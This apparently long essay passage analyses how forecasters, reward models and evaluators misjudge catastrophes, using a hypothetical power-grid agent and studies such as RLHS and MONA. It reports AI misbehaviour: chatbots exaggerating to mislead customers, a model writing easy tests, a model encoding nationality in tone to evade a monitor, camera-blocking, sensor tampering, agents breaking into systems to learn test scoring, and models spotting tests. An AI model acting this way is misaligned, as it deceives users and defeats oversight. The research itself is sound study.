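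Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, so for distant questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for the whole group. But that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together. Reciprocal scoring also cannot detect an error that everyone shares, because it rewards participants for predicting the panel's opinion even when that opinion is wrong.

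### Why the gap stayed open

The institute paid people for persuasive arguments as well as for forecasts, yet four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed rather than weighing the evidence methodically, and if people do this more freely when no result will prove them wrong in their lifetimes. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

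That pattern fits the explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that the danger will come late. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems in 2060 would make unremarkable forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100.

There are also more ordinary explanations. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants described long delays between messages, hastily written notes, and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. According to the full report, as quoted by another reader, about 42 percent of the experts but only 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. The experts may therefore have been more worried than colleagues who did not take part.

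The most and least worried participants also made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators, which makes their dispute hard to settle. If both sides give some development a 30 percent chance by 2030, its arrival isn't evidence for one side over the other. To use the grid agent's first year to judge between the two sides, developers first have to find an event that people who fear a collapse consider more likely than people who dismiss one do.

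People's estimates may depend on the format they answer in. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, a survey of the public found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. They probably are, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates of extinction caused by AI.

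### How the near-term questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

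They were too optimistic about climate technology, however. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because the forecasters were too cautious about some technologies and too optimistic about others, developers cannot correct such forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

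Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either.

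The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Their success reflects a weakness of the test as much as of the forecasters. A formula that always predicts no national blackout will be right every year until one happens, but it gives no information about when that will be.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The study had only 38 questions, many of them on related subjects, so it could have missed a modest link. But it gives developers no basis for choosing between a 3 percent and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction according to who forecast the last three years better.

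The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts on AI. Its 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmark scores are much easier to check than forecasts of harm, and people who underestimate how fast AI improves may still overestimate the damage it will do.

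### A capability that came early

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

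AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 questions about practical laboratory work, written with the help of 57 virologists. Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants expected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the threshold as already crossed, and the institute says this happened in the months after the survey.

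If the experts meant what they said, they should then have raised their estimate to 1.5 percent. Nobody seems to have asked them again, but later in 2025 the institute asked a different group a similar question. These 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3 percent, although the model had already passed the test and the new question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. Some may not have known about the result, and others may have doubted that a test score made an epidemic more likely. Either way, what people say they would think if something happened can be a poor guide to what they think once it has happened.

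The experts were more hopeful about precautions, though they were again judging situations that nobody has observed. Their median estimate was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4 percent if AI companies also had strong safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### The laboratory trial

The later group of 77 also forecast the results of an experiment, so their accuracy can be checked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet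 and half to also use the leading language models, without the usual safety filters.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent) succeeded, as did four of the 77 who also had the models (5.2 percent). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what the forecasters expected before they knew the result.

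| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Here the forecasters overestimated the success rate with language models. If the true rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12 percent would produce five or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time.

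The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they no longer notice how much skill it takes. However, there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. On one task, experts instead underestimated beginners. They expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, but 55 percent of the internet group managed it.

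The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The forecasters had expected the success rate to rise from 12 to 27 percent, or 2.25 times, which is inside that range. They may therefore have been right about the relative benefit, even though they were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

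The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Anyone who forecasts harm from AI has to estimate both steps, and errors in opposite directions may or may not partly cancel out. Similarly, an engineer might underestimate how well the grid agent will forecast demand and overestimate how well the control room will use its advice.

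Learning the result changed forecasts of an outbreak only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

### Weighting experts by their answers

If experts differ in skill, developers might do better to give more weight to the answers of the more skilled. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5, 50, and 95 percent chance of falling below.

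The analyst then counts how often the true answers fell in each of the four intervals. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with exactly those counts scores 1. An expert with two answers at each extreme scores about 0.62, and one with five at each extreme scores about 0.0001.

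A second score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can capture the true value by giving enormous ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration affects the weight most, because it can vary by a factor of thousands while the other score usually varies much less. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

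Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies of this kind in 2017. They used most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. On a measure that combines calibration and narrowness, weighted averages beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, while equal weights gave better calibration. Narrower ranges are worth some loss of calibration for many decisions, but they may not be for a catastrophe, because the outcomes that matter most lie at the far end of the range, which a narrower range is most likely to leave out.

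Suitable test questions for an unprecedented harm are also hard to find. Developers could ask engineers how many customers lost power in particular storms, or how long certain repairs took. An engineer who answers these well understands ordinary outages, but may know nothing about how an AI agent could cause a new kind of failure. The one person who understands that failure might be overconfident about repair times and receive a weight of zero. Famous disasters make poor test questions because the experts already know the answers. Since the analyst writes all the questions, weighting cannot add a danger that nobody has thought to ask about.

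### AI forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts too, and how they rank against people depends on the method of comparison. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* compares o3 with ten forecasters hired by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. It gives a Brier score of 0.1352 for o3 and a median of 0.0225 for the experts over 157 questions, and concludes that the experts are still well ahead. But the experts' mean score was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's score. If o3's score is also a mean, as published Brier scores usually are, the comparison does not show that the experts were better.

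The difference between the two averages matters for rare events. A forecaster who is confident and usually right has a very low median error, but the median hides the few times they were confident and wrong, which are the times that count in a catastrophe.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's regularly updated test, offers a better comparison. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101 (lower is better), and the institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may already have closed.

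Even a model that beats every superforecaster on such questions would have a track record only on events that resolve quickly and happen fairly often. Developers could ask it about thousands of blackout scenarios in different wordings and look for contradictions, which no panel of people would have the patience for. But much of its knowledge comes from human writing, so it may share the errors of the people it replaces. If it does, its agreement with them would be weak evidence that either is right.

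## What does an AI system learn from mistaken foresight?

Suppose engineers, superforecasters and language models rate the grid agent's plans, and all of them are somewhat wrong about national blackouts. Developers train a reward model on these ratings, then use it to train the agent. Some of the mistakes cancel out, but others reach the agent intact, and it may act on them far more often than chance would suggest.

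### Which errors survive training

Training adjusts a reward model's predictions to fit evaluators' ratings as closely as possible. Suppose 1,000 evaluators each rate a different description of a hospital losing power, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the model treats the descriptions as alike, it cannot match every rating, so it predicts a value near the average. The individual errors then shift that prediction by only about 0.06 points (2/√1,000).

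As in any panel, this averaging does not remove the shared error *b*. If all the evaluators rate the outage 3 points too mild because they forget about the generators' fuel, the reward model learns to rate it 3 points too mild.

Random errors can also remain when there are few ratings. With four ratings instead of 1,000, the remaining error is typically about 1 point. Developers usually have far more examples of ordinary behavior than of catastrophes, so a reward model is likely to be least precise about the outcomes that matter most.

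### Why the agent finds the mistakes

An error of 1 point would do little harm if the agent picked its plans at random, but training pushes it toward the plans with the highest scores. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If all the plans are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-scoring plan out of 10 is overrated by an average of about 1.5 points. The average rises to about 3.2 points with 1,000 plans and about 4.9 with a million.

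Searching through more plans also makes an agent more likely to find the rare ones whose dangers evaluators miss. Suppose one plan in 1,000 saves money by running down the hospitals' fuel reserves, and no evaluator sees the danger. A human operator who considers a handful of plans will probably never come across one. An agent that compares 5,000 plans has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one, and that plan will score well because it saves money and looks harmless. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone starts aiming at it.

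Developers usually restrain the search with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the standard formula, the penalty is a constant multiplied by the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become. With a constant of 0.1, making an output 1,000 times more probable subtracts about 0.7 points of reward, so training still favors an output that the reward model overrates by 2 points.

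They can also ask evaluators to rate the plans the agent now favors, as ReQueST did with its high-reward scenes. This corrects random errors, and mistakes that evaluators recognize once they see them. It does not help with the fuel reserves if evaluators read the new plan and still miss the danger.

### What comparisons record

Evaluators in RLHF usually choose between two outputs. To turn their choices into rewards, developers commonly assume that

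*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the model gives to the two outputs. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. Developers run it in reverse, looking for rewards that reproduce the choices people made:

| Share of evaluators who prefer A | Learned gap, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
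| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| 100% | no finite value fits best |

In the last row, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so the result depends on how long the developers train the model and what limits they put on its rewards.

Practically everyone would agree that a million deaths are worse than 100, and that 110 deaths are worse than 100. If the reward model learned from each pair separately, it would put about the same gap between outcomes that differ by 10 deaths as between outcomes that differ by 999,900, because the gap reflects how consistently people answer. Consistency is a reasonable stand-in for the size of a difference when evaluators compare two similar paragraphs of text, since people hesitate over close cases, but not when the outcomes contain numbers that anyone can put in order.

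The learned scale then depends on which pairs the developers include. Suppose they compare 1 death with 10, 10 with 100, and so on up to a million, and 99 percent of evaluators give the expected answer each time. The reward falls by 4.6 at every step, which makes the scale logarithmic, though nobody chose it as a measure of harm. A hundred deaths are two steps down from one death and a million are six, so the drop for a million is only three times the drop for a hundred.

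### How a compressed scale leads to gambling

Evaluators who rate outcomes one at a time can produce the same scale by adding about one point for every tenfold increase in deaths. Suppose the reward model has learned that an outcome's badness is log₁₀(1 + deaths), and the agent minimizes expected badness, which means that it multiplies the badness of each outcome by its probability. It has two options:

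| Option | Expected deaths | Expected badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths for certain | 100 | 2.0 |
| A 1% chance of a million deaths, otherwise none | 10,000 | 0.01 × 6.0 = 0.06 |

The agent chooses the gamble, although it has 100 times as many expected deaths. It would keep choosing the gamble until the chance of a million deaths reached about 33 percent. An agent that minimized expected deaths would refuse the gamble at any chance above 1 in 10,000.

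A real grid agent could face this kind of choice in a storm. It can disconnect one district, which will certainly kill some people there, or keep everyone connected and risk a national collapse. Any scale that grows more slowly than the number of deaths gives a small chance of a huge disaster less weight than a certain loss with the same expected deaths, so an agent using such a scale leans toward keeping everyone connected.

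How far the agent leans toward gambling depends on the scope elasticity β. If badness is proportional to deaths raised to the power β, the two options in the table tie when β is exactly 0.5, and the agent gambles whenever β is lower. The survey about birds dying in oil ponds implied a β of about 0.02.

The ratings in this example were all in the right order. That would be enough if the agent only chose between outcomes that were certain to happen, but once it multiplies ratings by probabilities, the distances between the ratings matter too. Developers could try to convert the ratings back into deaths first, but an error of half a point in a rating would then make the number of deaths wrong by a factor of about 3.

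They could instead ask evaluators to compare the gambles. Someone who prefers 100 certain deaths to a 1 percent chance of a million deaths shows that they consider a million deaths more than 100 times as bad as 100 deaths. This captures information that ordinary comparisons lose, but it requires people to weigh small probabilities, which they do unreliably.

### Labeling an outcome as never acceptable

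Evaluators could also label the death of a million people "never acceptable" instead of giving it a number. If the agent must reject any plan with a real chance of such an outcome, it rejects the gamble and accepts the 100 deaths. Compressing the scale cannot cause this mistake, because the evaluators only have to recognize that a million deaths is unacceptable, without judging how much worse it is than 100.

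This works only if the label acts as a ban. ReQueST gave its "unsafe" label a fixed reward, −10 in one experiment. At a 1 percent chance of disaster, a 10-point penalty lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, so the agent in the table would still gamble. The penalty would have to be more than 200 points to stop it, and more than 2,000 if the chance of disaster were 0.1 percent. Whoever sets the penalty is deciding how much risk of a catastrophe to accept, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

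A strict ban would rule out every plan for running a national grid, because each carries some chance of a collapse, even the plan of leaving everything alone. Developers therefore have to set a limit on that chance, such as 1 in 100,000, and someone has to estimate which plans exceed it, which is difficult, as is the judgment of severity that this estimate replaces.

The agent will also make strange choices near the line. If "never acceptable" begins at 10,000 deaths, the agent will accept 9,999 certain deaths to avoid a 1 percent chance of 10,001. In an emergency where every option is over the line, the label gives the agent no reason to prefer 20,000 deaths to two million. Developers could add a second rule for those cases, but it would have to measure severity again. The label also can't rule out a plan whose danger nobody has noticed, because nobody would apply the label to it.

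### Showing evaluators what happened next

The errors discussed so far come from the evaluators themselves, but an AI system can also cause evaluators to make errors if it earns a higher rating by making its advice sound better than it is.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chatbots that advise customers. It distinguishes foresight feedback, which people give before they know the consequences and must therefore base on a prediction, from hindsight feedback, which they give after seeing the real or simulated consequences.

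They define both values using *U*, the total benefit the person gets from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. The foresight value is the expected value of *U* under the person's beliefs at the end of the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected value of *U* under a separate model of the world that is not given the conversation.

Suppose a television has a 20 percent chance of meeting a customer's needs, and *U* is 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The hindsight value of buying it is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 95 percent, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A chatbot trained on foresight feedback can therefore raise its reward by exaggerating. Hindsight feedback depends on how the television turns out, which exaggerating does not change. The world model may be inaccurate, but what the chatbot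 tells the customer cannot affect the model's errors.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise customers on three products whose features the customers could not see. A larger language model played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy and said which chatbot it preferred, either immediately or after learning whether its purchase met its requirement. The training used no human ratings. In one version, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback received nearly perfect ratings from the simulated customer, while the customer's benefit fell to −0.71 on a scale where −1 means buying the wrong product and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable one. With hindsight feedback, the benefit was 0.18.

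Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom made one imaginary purchase.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on keeping or returning the purchase | 64% | 23% |

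People could not tell the two chatbots apart before they learned the outcome. Their immediate ratings slightly favored the chatbot that misled them, so developers who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to worry.

Using a language model as the customer seems to have worked in this setting. In a separate check on 10 shopping scenarios, the model chose the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people every time. But with so few scenarios, a perfect result would still occur about 5 percent of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 74 percent.

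### From televisions to blackouts

Shoppers' mistakes are weak evidence about how people misjudge catastrophes. The shoppers were misled by false statements about facts the chatbot had access to. The researchers had written the product descriptions, so they knew the truth, and once a customer bought something, a single fact showed whether the customer had been misled. An evaluator who misjudges a national blackout may have received only true statements but not know how voltage behaves or what depends on the water pumps. There is no equivalent of a product description to check their judgment against.

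Simulated disasters are only as accurate as the simulator, just as generated scenes are only as accurate as the environment model. If the simulator leaves out the kind of collapse that a plan would cause, the evaluator sees no collapse and rates the plan highly.

The hindsight was incomplete even in the shop. One chatbot told a customer that the only dishwasher with adjustable racks was a $950 model, when a $770 model had them too. The simulated customer learned only about the machine it bought, so it never found out that it had overpaid. Liang and colleagues report this as a failure of the method. A simulation of the grid could similarly reward an agent for shifting harm to outcomes the simulation doesn't cover, such as deaths months after the power returns.

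Even with an accurate simulator, evaluators who watch only a few winters will usually miss a rare collapse, and comparing outcomes in pairs then rewards the more dangerous plan. Suppose one plan is cheap and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a national collapse, while another is slightly more expensive and safe. If evaluators see one winter under each plan, they prefer the cheap one in 999 of 1,000 cases. By the comparison formula, the reward model learns a gap of 6.9 in favor of the cheap plan, whether the collapse would kill 100 people or a million. An engineer with good foresight might have rejected the cheap plan on reading it.

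Other recent methods use hindsight to improve the AI system's own foresight. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had an agent predict whether it would succeed and gave extra weight to the attempts where it had predicted wrongly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to name likely pitfalls before starting a task, using its failed attempts as lessons. In a setting where the agent nearly always failed at first, it had no successes after ordinary training, but adding these lessons raised its success rate to 60.6 percent. Both methods learn from completed attempts, so they also need a simulator to learn from a catastrophe.

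### The case for rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach in *MONA*. They worry that an agent that learns from outcomes could find a plan that scores well in a way no human understands. Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), replaces real outcomes with an overseer's foresight.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses each action to maximize the reward it gets now plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent maximizes

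immediate reward + the overseer's approval

for the current step alone. The overseer gives approval by predicting how useful the step will be, without seeing what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only out of steps that the overseer considers useful.

The grid agent might, for example, recalibrate a voltage sensor and then be rewarded for steady readings. An honest calibration earns 0.6 points of approval from the overseer, and the later readings earn 0.5. A calibration that hides fluctuations looks slightly odd and earns only 0.5 points of approval, but the later readings earn 1.0. Under ordinary training, the agent learns to hide the fluctuations because the total is 1.5 rather than 1.1. Under MONA, only the approval counts when the agent calibrates the sensor. Honest calibration earns 0.1 more, so the agent has no reason to tamper. This works even if the overseer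 doesn't recognize the tampering, as long as they see no particular benefit in it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. It got high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards during training but wrote better programs.

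In the second environment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and skeptically for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

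The third was a simple grid where an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with a box. The researchers added random noise to the overseer's approval. With enough noise, an agent that looked only one step ahead no longer did the task well. An agent that looked somewhat further ahead could still do it without blocking the camera, but one that looked too far ahead blocked the camera.

That result is encouraging about random errors in foresight but provides little evidence about shared ones. The other two environments come closer to testing shared errors, since the overseer there ignored important things, such as whether the tests covered every case. But the overseer's approval never favored a step that led to disaster. If the overseer of the power grid wrongly believes that running down fuel reserves is harmless, a MONA agent will learn to run them down, and nothing that happens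 afterwards will correct that behavior.

### What each method leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues, responding to the proposal for simulated hindsight, accept that it may help with sycophancy, in which a system tells people what they want to hear, because a single misleading answer is enough to earn the reward. They are concerned about plans in which an early step sets up a later one. In the loan environment, they made approval depend on the decision of a second, fixed model that read the summary. The hidden signals came back because the summarizer learned to influence that model through its tone.

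They rank ways of giving approval by how safe they expect each to be. An overseer's own prediction ranks near the top, and a simulation in which the AI system carries out the whole plan ranks near the bottom. They still consider such a simulation better than nothing, because the agent cannot learn to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

MONA still has the weakness that simulated hindsight was meant to fix. Its agent benefits from making the overseer think that a step will turn out well, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the method cannot stop a harmful act that takes only one step. They advise developers to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but on a grid already under strain, opening one switch might be too large a step.

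The method also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. A grid agent might likewise miss an unusual way of preventing a blackout. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much the developers trust their measure of success. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is good, but a surprising plan that scores well on a flawed reward model could be brilliant or disastrous.

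Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. They considered those systems' potential for harm limited and thought developers could still detect and correct most unintended behavior before it did catastrophic damage. That advice may already need revising, because eighteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find out how a test was scored.

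Neither a simulator nor an overseer's judgment seems sufficient alone as feedback about a catastrophe. A simulator can reveal a consequence that the overseer missed, and an overseer can object to a plan that succeeds only by exploiting the simulator. Developers could use simulations to inform the overseer while basing the reward on the overseer's judgment of the step. The agent should not control the simulations, because some of the danger would return if it learned to produce misleading ones.

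### When the evaluator is a language model

Language models already do much of this rating, as they did in the shopping experiments, and they could rate far more blackout scenarios than people. They would be especially useful if they did not share people's insensitivity to the size of a harm. The evidence so far suggests that whether they share it depends heavily on the model and on how developers ask for the ratings.

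Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When nine commercial and open models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the ratings grew much more slowly than the sums. The exponents relating ratings to sums, which play the same role as β, ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At those values, a sum 60 times as large gets a rating between 1.04 and 4.5 times as high.

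When two of the models rated all the sums together in one list, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Human judgments also improve when people see outcomes side by side, but the change here was large. The improvement may not carry over to catastrophes, because a model that spreads its ratings evenly across the range from one death to a million would rate 10 deaths and 1,000 deaths almost the same. £12 is also a trivial sum, so these ratings of feelings are only indirect evidence about how models judge mass death.

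A second experiment used the kind of survey that economists developed for oil spills. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various levels of tax. One option covered the local river basin, and another covered a region about 25 times as large. The larger option should be worth at least as much because it included the local basin. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every such comparison that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower value on the larger region in five of eight comparisons, although only one of those failures was statistically significant. The researchers could not measure Claude Haiku 4.5's valuations at first because it recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year.

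A model can pass this test with little sensitivity. In one of the researchers' estimates, Sonnet 5 valued a certain improvement at $1,155 a year for the local basin and $1,463 for the whole region, a β of about 0.07. People in the original survey gave about $316 for the basin and $300 for the region. A household may reasonably care most about its own river, so these figures do not prove that anyone made a mistake. But passing shows only that the model did not contradict itself, and Alexander and Kling stress that coherent answers can still be wrong.

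There is less evidence about how models value human lives. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices between outcomes to infer how much they value different numbers of lives, then fitted a logarithmic curve to the results. If that curve describes a model well, the model has the same compressed scale as the agent that gambled with a million lives. However, the researchers chose the logarithmic form, so their use of it does not show that models value lives this way. They also found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. An evaluator with such preferences would rate the same blackout differently depending on the country.

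Language models also make errors. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people became moderately more willing to ban a social media user when the description spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, while some of the larger commercial models reversed their answer completely. Models from the GPT-4 and Claude families also reversed their answer when the description mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". A developer who adds one emotional sentence to a blackout scenario could therefore change an AI evaluator's verdict more than a person's.

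*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that, when judging character, models generally showed at least as much bias in favor of victims as people did, but did not show a related human bias against victims who had earlier given consent. Developers cannot assume that an AI evaluator has the same faults as a person, or that it lacks them.

A model may identify severe harm and still choose an action that causes it. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models playing managers avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more severe, but many still frequently chose the harmful option when it served their goal. An accurate reward model would not fix this problem unless training also changed what the agent does.

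Averaging 1,000 answers from one model to the same question removes the variation between them but not the model's consistent errors. A panel of different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. But developers can easily vary the number of deaths in thousands of scenarios and reject an AI evaluator whose ratings do not change in response.

Liang and colleagues also simulated the outcomes of the chatbot's advice with the chatbot's own underlying model instead of the larger one. The customer's benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, but the outcome in that shop depended on a product's listed features. If one model writes the grid agent's plans, simulates the winter that follows and rates the result, a hazard outside the model's knowledge will be missing from the plans, the simulation and the rating.

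## Can human foresight show that an AI system is safe to release?

Suppose the grid agent's developers write 1,000 descriptions of emergencies and train the agent until evaluators approve of its actions in all of them. This is useful even if some descriptions are unrealistic and the list has gaps, because every mistake the agent stops making is an improvement. But the developers may also want to cite the agent's success as evidence that it is safe to connect to the real grid. Safety on the real grid depends on every situation the agent will meet, including those nobody described.

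The scenarios used in training are poor evidence that an AI system is safe to release, since the system may have learned the answers to those particular cases. Developers need new scenarios to test it, but if the same people write them, they will probably have the same gaps.

### What a clean record can prove

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

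(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

A failure rate of 0.3 percent is far too high if the failures are catastrophes. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 switching decisions a day could fail 30 times daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Showing that the yearly chance of a national collapse is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 years of operation without one. Developers can simulate that many years, but the bound then applies only to the simulated grid.

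The trials also have to be independent. If the 1,000 descriptions are 20 versions each of 50 storms, and the agent treats all versions of a storm alike, the developers have effectively run 50 trials, and the bound is about 6 percent.

### Why written scenarios are not a sample

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the agent will face in use, which scenarios written by people are not. Suppose 99 percent of real situations resemble the written scenarios, and the agent never fails in those. In the other 1 percent, it fails 5 percent of the time. The agent could pass a million written scenarios, and the rule would put its failure rate below 3 in a million, but its actual rate would be 500 in a million.

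Testing on written scenarios can also overestimate risk. Writers tend to choose hard cases, so an agent that handles 1,000 severe emergencies may fail less often in ordinary use than the bound on its failure rate would imply. But developers can rely on this only if they know that real use contains nothing harder, which again requires them to judge situations they have not seen.

The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because an agent's own decisions help determine which situations it reaches. Human operators of a power grid keep some lines in reserve, so a scenario writer who has worked with them may never describe a grid with every line at its limit. An agent may create that situation on the first cold day it runs the grid, because that is the cheapest way to meet demand.

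An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognize when they are being tested. If an agent does, even perfectly representative trials are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

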